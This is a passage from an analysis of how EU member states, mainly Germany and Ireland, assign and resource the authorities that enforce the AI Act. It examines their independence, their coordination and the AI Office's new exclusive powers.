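Both countries follow the Act's defaults for the first two products, so the company deals with a medical device regulator and a financial supervisor whether or not the country has a central authority. In Germany, it may first have to find out which Land authority is responsible for its device.

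Germany and Ireland differ on the hiring tool. German law gives the Bundesnetzagentur every system that it doesn't assign to another authority, so every system has a responsible authority. The Irish regulations of 2025 use a list instead. They name the enterprise minister as a competent authority in general terms, but make no body responsible for market surveillance of hiring tools. The regulations of July 2026 may have filled this gap. If they have, the company will answer to three authorities in Ireland, the same number as in Germany.

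Credit scoring could bring in a fourth. If the company also sells its system to landlords for checking tenants, that use is no longer directly connected with a bank's services. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably be responsible for it. In Ireland, the 2025 regulations again don't make clear which authority would be.

The gap does little harm yet, because the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027. The 2025 regulations also name no specific authority for chatbots and deepfakes, which is more urgent because most of the transparency rules for them began to apply in August 2026. A list can work as well as a general rule if someone checks it for omissions.

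### How many authorities there are

CMS fears that distributing supervision across the EU will produce too many interpretations of the Act. Its figure of around 2,000 market surveillance authorities, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, is striking but needs careful interpretation.

The figure appears to come from the Commission's general lists of product safety authorities. CMS refers to 38 categories of product, including cosmetics, tobacco, crystal glass and textile labels, while the Irish regulations divide the notifying role across only 12 product laws. The CMS total also counts regional offices separately, such as an inspectorate in Madeira and the occupational safety division of an agency in northern Finland. The total is therefore closer to a count of bodies that might deal with a product containing AI than of bodies that a state has chosen to supervise AI.

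Cabas Arráiz's count of 41 market surveillance authorities is almost certainly too low. Ireland's 13 alone would make up nearly a third of it, and Latvia is considering 12 to 14. If every member state had as many as Ireland, the total would be about 350. That is only a rough guide, since Cyprus has far fewer and Germany's Länder could add many more, but it seems a better basis for discussion than either published figure.

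### Whether they can apply one law consistently

Even 350 authorities could leave gaps, overlap or interpret the same rule differently. Suppose a company trains its credit-scoring system and its hiring tool on similar personal data, and both score women lower. The Act's requirements for training data are the same for both systems. A financial supervisor might accept the company's correction because the credit scores still predict defaults well, while a labour regulator might reject nearly the same correction in the hiring tool. CMS expects some such unpredictability, at least in the first years.

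The Act barely defines the tasks of the single point of contact, the first feature that supporters of distribution can point to. The authorities themselves describe the role mainly as passing on information. Much of the Bundesnetzagentur's list fits that description, and Slovenia's Agency for Communication Networks and Services describes itself as a link between the EU institutions, authorities abroad and people and companies in Slovenia.

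Neither description includes settling a disagreement between two regulators, so a contact point can't do much for a company that has received different answers from them.

In Ireland, anyone may complain to the country's AI Office or to a market surveillance authority. The office first assesses the complaint and may send it to the right authority, in which case it must tell the complainant. The authorities must also send the office copies of their annual reports to the Commission, so it should be able to spot differences between authorities. If the authorities share the office's experts, they are more likely to judge similar systems in similar ways. Sharing experts also partly answers the German government's worry that separate authorities would compete for scarce specialists.

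Under the Oireachtas' law, the office is only to "encourage" consistent supervision, and its listed functions do not include overruling a sector authority. Germany's coordination centre has no more power in this respect. But the Bundesnetzagentur decides many cases itself, so other authorities can see how it applies the rules. The Irish office will have to persuade sector authorities without cases of its own, unless it has been given an area to supervise.

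At EU level, each member state has one representative on the European AI Board, who is also supposed to help that state's authorities work together. One of the Board's permanent groups brings together market surveillance and notifying authorities from across the EU. Ireland's medical device regulator can therefore compare approaches with Finland's, which may matter more for medical devices than agreeing with the Central Bank of Ireland. A separate panel of up to 60 independent experts can advise national authorities that ask for help.

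Article 81 also sets out a formal procedure for disputes between states. When an authority acts against a system, the Commission or an authority in another member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. CMS hopes this will solve most consistency problems. The procedure should help when one country bans a product that others allow. It is less useful when a regulator wrongly fails to act against a system, because there is no measure to object to, and it was not designed for disagreements between two regulators in the same country.

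## Are the authorities independent, and do they have the staff and money?

Under the AI Act, Germany's lead authority and Ireland's group of sector regulators must both use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (Article 70(1)), and each state must give its authorities enough staff, money and expertise (Article 70(3)). The independence requirement is less strict than it sounds, and outsiders have few ways to check whether the authorities have enough resources.

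### Two standards of independence

Article 70(1) governs how an authority behaves. It has no rule on who appoints the authority's head, who may dismiss that person or whether a minister may give instructions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. Article 68 does forbid the experts on the Act's scientific panel to take instructions from anyone, but Article 70 doesn't extend that ban to national authorities.

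EU law is much stricter about data protection authorities. Article 52 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to act with "complete independence", which includes freedom from instructions, their own staff and a separate budget. The Court of Justice had already interpreted that phrase strictly under an older law in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) in 2010. It ruled against Germany because the governments of the Länder could oversee the authorities that checked how private companies used personal data. The risk of interference was enough, even without proof that it had happened, because officials who know that a government can overrule them may decide cases to suit it. In 2014 the Court also ruled against Hungary, which had ended its data protection commissioner's term early.

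The AI Act applies a similar standard only to some high-risk systems. Article 74(8) covers AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and elections, including biometric systems used for these purposes. For these systems, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those conditions include a fixed term of office and strict limits on dismissal. An authority that can lawfully supervise hiring tools may therefore not qualify to supervise police use of face recognition.

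Germany's data protection authorities read the phrase about another body narrowly. Their joint conference, the DSK, argued in October 2025 that it was meant for states where a separate independent body already supervised data protection in policing. The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) relies mainly on recital 159 in the Act's preamble, which mentions powers that these authorities hold under the Directive. But the article allows "any other authority" appointed under the same conditions, and a preamble can't override it. Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, also seems to read the phrase more broadly. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), he described the alternative to members of the European Parliament as another authority "satisfying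 the same conditions". A state can probably create a new body for this work if that body is truly independent.

### The case for data protection authorities

In May 2024, the German data protection authorities declared themselves ready to take on market surveillance of AI in general in DSK's *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024), citing their experience with fundamental rights and their established ways of working together. Two months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, made a more limited proposal. It recommended data protection authorities for all the uses in Article 74(8), and asked governments to consider them for other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights through the use of personal data. It also said that authorities that took on this work should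 become the single point of contact.

Data protection authorities' independence is one reason for choosing them. Another is that they will examine many of the same systems anyway. The AI Act leaves their existing powers untouched, so a police force that uses face recognition answers to them for its use of personal data, whoever supervises it under the AI Act. The DSK argued that giving supervision under the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur would create the duplicate structures that the German government said it wanted to avoid, which seems right for these systems.

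In September 2025 the data protection authorities of the Länder accused the digital ministry of weakening fundamental rights. They said the AI Act had already assigned them the supervision of these sensitive systems (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden*, 2025). That was an overstatement, because Article 74(8) gives member states a choice. Sombetzki (2025), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, asked instead for independent, competent supervision of sensitive state uses and a compulsory register of AI in federal authorities. A register would help any supervisor find the systems it needs to inspect. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also sought a larger role while parliament was considering what became Law 132/2025.

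By March 2026 the debate had moved towards cooperation. Wiewiórowski acknowledged that member states had made different choices and called for closer cooperation between the authorities, whether or not they had a formal role under the AI Act. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, took a similar position before the Bundestag's hearing that month. The BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) proposes that data protection authorities write binding guidelines on data protection law for market surveillance authorities and take part directly in complex cases.

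The commissioner relied on a 2023 judgment involving Meta and the German competition authority, in which the Court of Justice required other regulators to consult the data protection authority when their cases raise questions of data protection law. The proposal would leave the Bundesnetzagentur in charge but let data protection authorities decide part of many cases. It is probably the most useful suggestion in the German debate, because it works whichever body a state has chosen.

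### Expertise and accountability

The German government mainly replied that data protection authorities have no experience of regulating products. The BfDI called this a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the AI Act uses their independence as the benchmark for the most sensitive systems. That is a good argument on independence, but it doesn't settle whether they have the expertise. Under Article 70(3), authorities need staff who understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and technical standards. Data protection authorities are strong in some of these fields, but testing whether a lift's AI fails safely requires different expertise.

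A telecoms regulator doesn't have all of this expertise either. The list supports matching authorities to uses of AI, as the EDPB partly did, rather than giving every use to one type of authority.

Defenders of the traditional arrangement can also argue that it is more democratic. Ministers have long overseen product inspectors and answered to parliament for them. If inspectors leave a dangerous toy on sale, members of parliament can question the minister and demand a change, whereas nobody can give orders to a fully independent authority. The Court considered a similar objection in *Commission v Germany* and found independence compatible with democracy, because parliament can still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports. Germany followed this approach by requiring its independent chamber to report to the Bundestag.

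Ministerial oversight of market surveillance authorities is mostly harmless for toys and lifts, because the government rarely makes them. It is harder to defend when the state itself uses the AI system.

Data protection authorities can have conflicts of interest too. The European Data Protection Supervisor carries out market surveillance of AI in EU institutions and assesses some of their biometric systems before use, so it may later have to investigate a system it passed. Wiewiórowski said his office had created an AI unit that was organisationally independent of its data protection work, and was considering new internal rules on how the two should cooperate.

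### Ministers and agencies close to government

Hungary made a minister its market surveillance authority. Article 70(1) probably allows this, because a minister can in principle decide individual cases without bias. But a prime minister can normally replace a minister at any time, so it is hard to see how a minister could meet the conditions of Article 74(8). Hungary needs another body for AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, and its data protection authority is the obvious candidate.

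A more serious gap concerns other state uses of AI, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits. This software can be high-risk, but it falls outside Article 74(8), so only the looser standard applies. A minister could end up investigating a colleague's department. If the software had wrongly cut off thousands of families, a thorough investigation would embarrass the minister's own government.

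Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for documents in such a case. Since the Digital Omnibus, they must send requests under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In this example, that authority would be the minister. The rights bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to go directly to the organisation concerned, so the protection depends heavily on those laws.

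Ireland kept its minister further from such conflicts by making the Data Protection Commission responsible for the Article 74(8) systems. The minister's remaining role is as a notifying authority, where the main risk is being too sympathetic to an industry that the same department promotes.

Germany chose an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute, treated the whole agency as independent and welcomed the choice of an existing independent authority. But if the whole agency clearly met the conditions of Article 74(8), a separate chamber would hardly be necessary. A more serious concern is that the Finance Ministry can make the final decision on AI in federal tax administration. The government may therefore decide a case about its own use of AI, which is difficult to reconcile with Article 70(1).

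An earlier German draft also gave the Bundesnetzagentur supervision of AI used by Länder police forces and state schools. The DSK objected that this breached the constitution, which reserves policing and schools for the Länder. The final law leaves those systems to authorities chosen by each Land. For police systems, each of the 16 Länder must still satisfy Article 74(8), so data protection authorities may get much of the work they wanted. VITAKO (2026), an association of municipal IT providers, feared that dividing supervision this way would fragment the rules. It asked for the federal coordination centre to have the power to issue binding interpretations, but the centre did not get that power.

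The independence of Spain's AESIA and Italy's ACN is harder to judge. AESIA belongs to a ministry and ACN answers to the prime minister, but neither arrangement proves that politicians influence individual cases. Their independence depends on whether politicians can give instructions in a case or remove the agency's head for an unwelcome decision. Viola's 2025 letter does not help answer this, because the European Commission did not ask about the independence of market surveillance authorities outside Article 74(8).

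Many of these bodies also have to help companies develop AI. The Act encourages this combination of roles by letting authorities advise small firms and requiring them to run regulatory sandboxes. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith during a sandbox pays no fine under the Act for breaches there. Market surveillance authorities must later take the sandbox report "positively into account". An authority may therefore have to judge a product it helped to shape, which is a good reason to separate sandbox staff from investigators.

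### What is known about staff and money

Article 70(6) requires each member state to report to the Commission on its authorities' staff and finances and to assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due two years later. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which may make recommendations. The article does not require the reports to be published.

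The reports may also be hard to compare. Viola's letter had only one sentence on resources, with no request to separate planned posts from filled ones. Governments assess their own funding, and in August 2025 most had not yet designated the authorities they were supposed to assess.

The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), an official body that checks the cost of German legislation, gave estimates for the KI-MIG on 9 February 2026. The table shows these estimates, which are based on the draft of 5 February.

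| Level of government | Yearly cost | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | about €15.9 million | about €4 million |
| Länder | about €33.1 million | about €28,000 |

These figures are estimates of the cost of the work the draft would create, not approved budgets. The federal figure covers all the federal authorities, not just the Bundesnetzagentur. If a post costs €100,000 a year, an assumption made here only for scale, €15.9 million would pay for about 160 people across those authorities. The Länder would have an average of about €2 million each, enough for about 20 people.

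The one-off figure for the Länder looks much too low. It comes to €1,750 for each of the 16, which would barely equip one inspector. The estimate may include most start-up costs in yearly spending, but a Land that needs a new supervisor for its police and schools will have to recruit and train people before it handles its first case.

The useful measure of an authority's staffing is how many people with the expertise listed in Article 70(3) work on the AI Act, and for how much of their time. Total headcount is a poor substitute because most employees of the Bundesnetzagentur, ACN or the Central Bank of Ireland work on energy networks, cybersecurity or banks. AESIA's total is more informative because the agency exists for AI, but posts in a staffing plan add no capacity to investigate until they are filled.

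Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, moved officers from other units to his office's AI team and recruited more with budgetary help from the European Parliament. In March 2026 he said that a pilot project would show whether the office could run a proper regulatory sandbox with its current staff and technology. Newly appointed authorities should probably be cautious about what they promise, since even an established supervisor is unsure of its capacity.

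National authorities can get help from experts on the Act's scientific panel, although their governments may have to pay the experts' fees. This should help small states with an occasional difficult case, but it won't replace permanent staff who can routinely follow up complaints.

### The systems that moved to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one developed by another company in its corporate group. The second covers AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office can inspect these systems, demand corrections and impose fines, much as a national authority could.

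The change to the first group is smaller than it may appear, because the Act already gave the AI Office power to supervise systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive, extended it to companies in the same corporate group and added the platforms. It also kept several exceptions, which the table illustrates.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
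| AI built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A start-up's hiring tool based on another company's model | National authority |
| An employer's use of a hiring tool from an outside company | National authority |
| AI in a medical device | National authority |
| AI that controls a power grid, from the model's own developer | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system, built on its own model | National authority |
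| AI for the courts, from the model's own developer | National authority |

The exception for policing is narrower, covering only systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide themselves. If a private company sells the police an analysis tool based on its own model, the wording appears to put the company under the AI Office, while the police remain under the national authority for how they use the tool. The AI Office is part of the Commission and is not the kind of independent body that Article 74(8) requires. The Omnibus therefore seems to have moved part of this sensitive area outside the safeguard that data protection authorities were defending.

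The reform relieves national authorities of some of the most technically demanding cases. A regulator in Malta no longer needs to investigate the maker of a chatbot used across Europe. If it suspects a breach, it can send a reasoned request through its contact point, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups also report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities.

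National authorities keep much of the work. They still supervise the many companies that build products on somebody else's model, and nearly all the organisations that use AI. They must also help the AI Office with inspections on their territory and with cases that involve a public authority's data. The reform probably reduces the number of very hard cases more than the total number of cases, so a state still needs staff for the rest.

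It also helps only if the AI Office can do the work. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That unit is only part of the office, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Omnibus's preamble calls for the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. If the office falls behind, national authorities can't simply take a case back, because the office has exclusive responsibility for these systems.

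By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers and report on the resources of national authorities. In a further report, due a year later, it must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.
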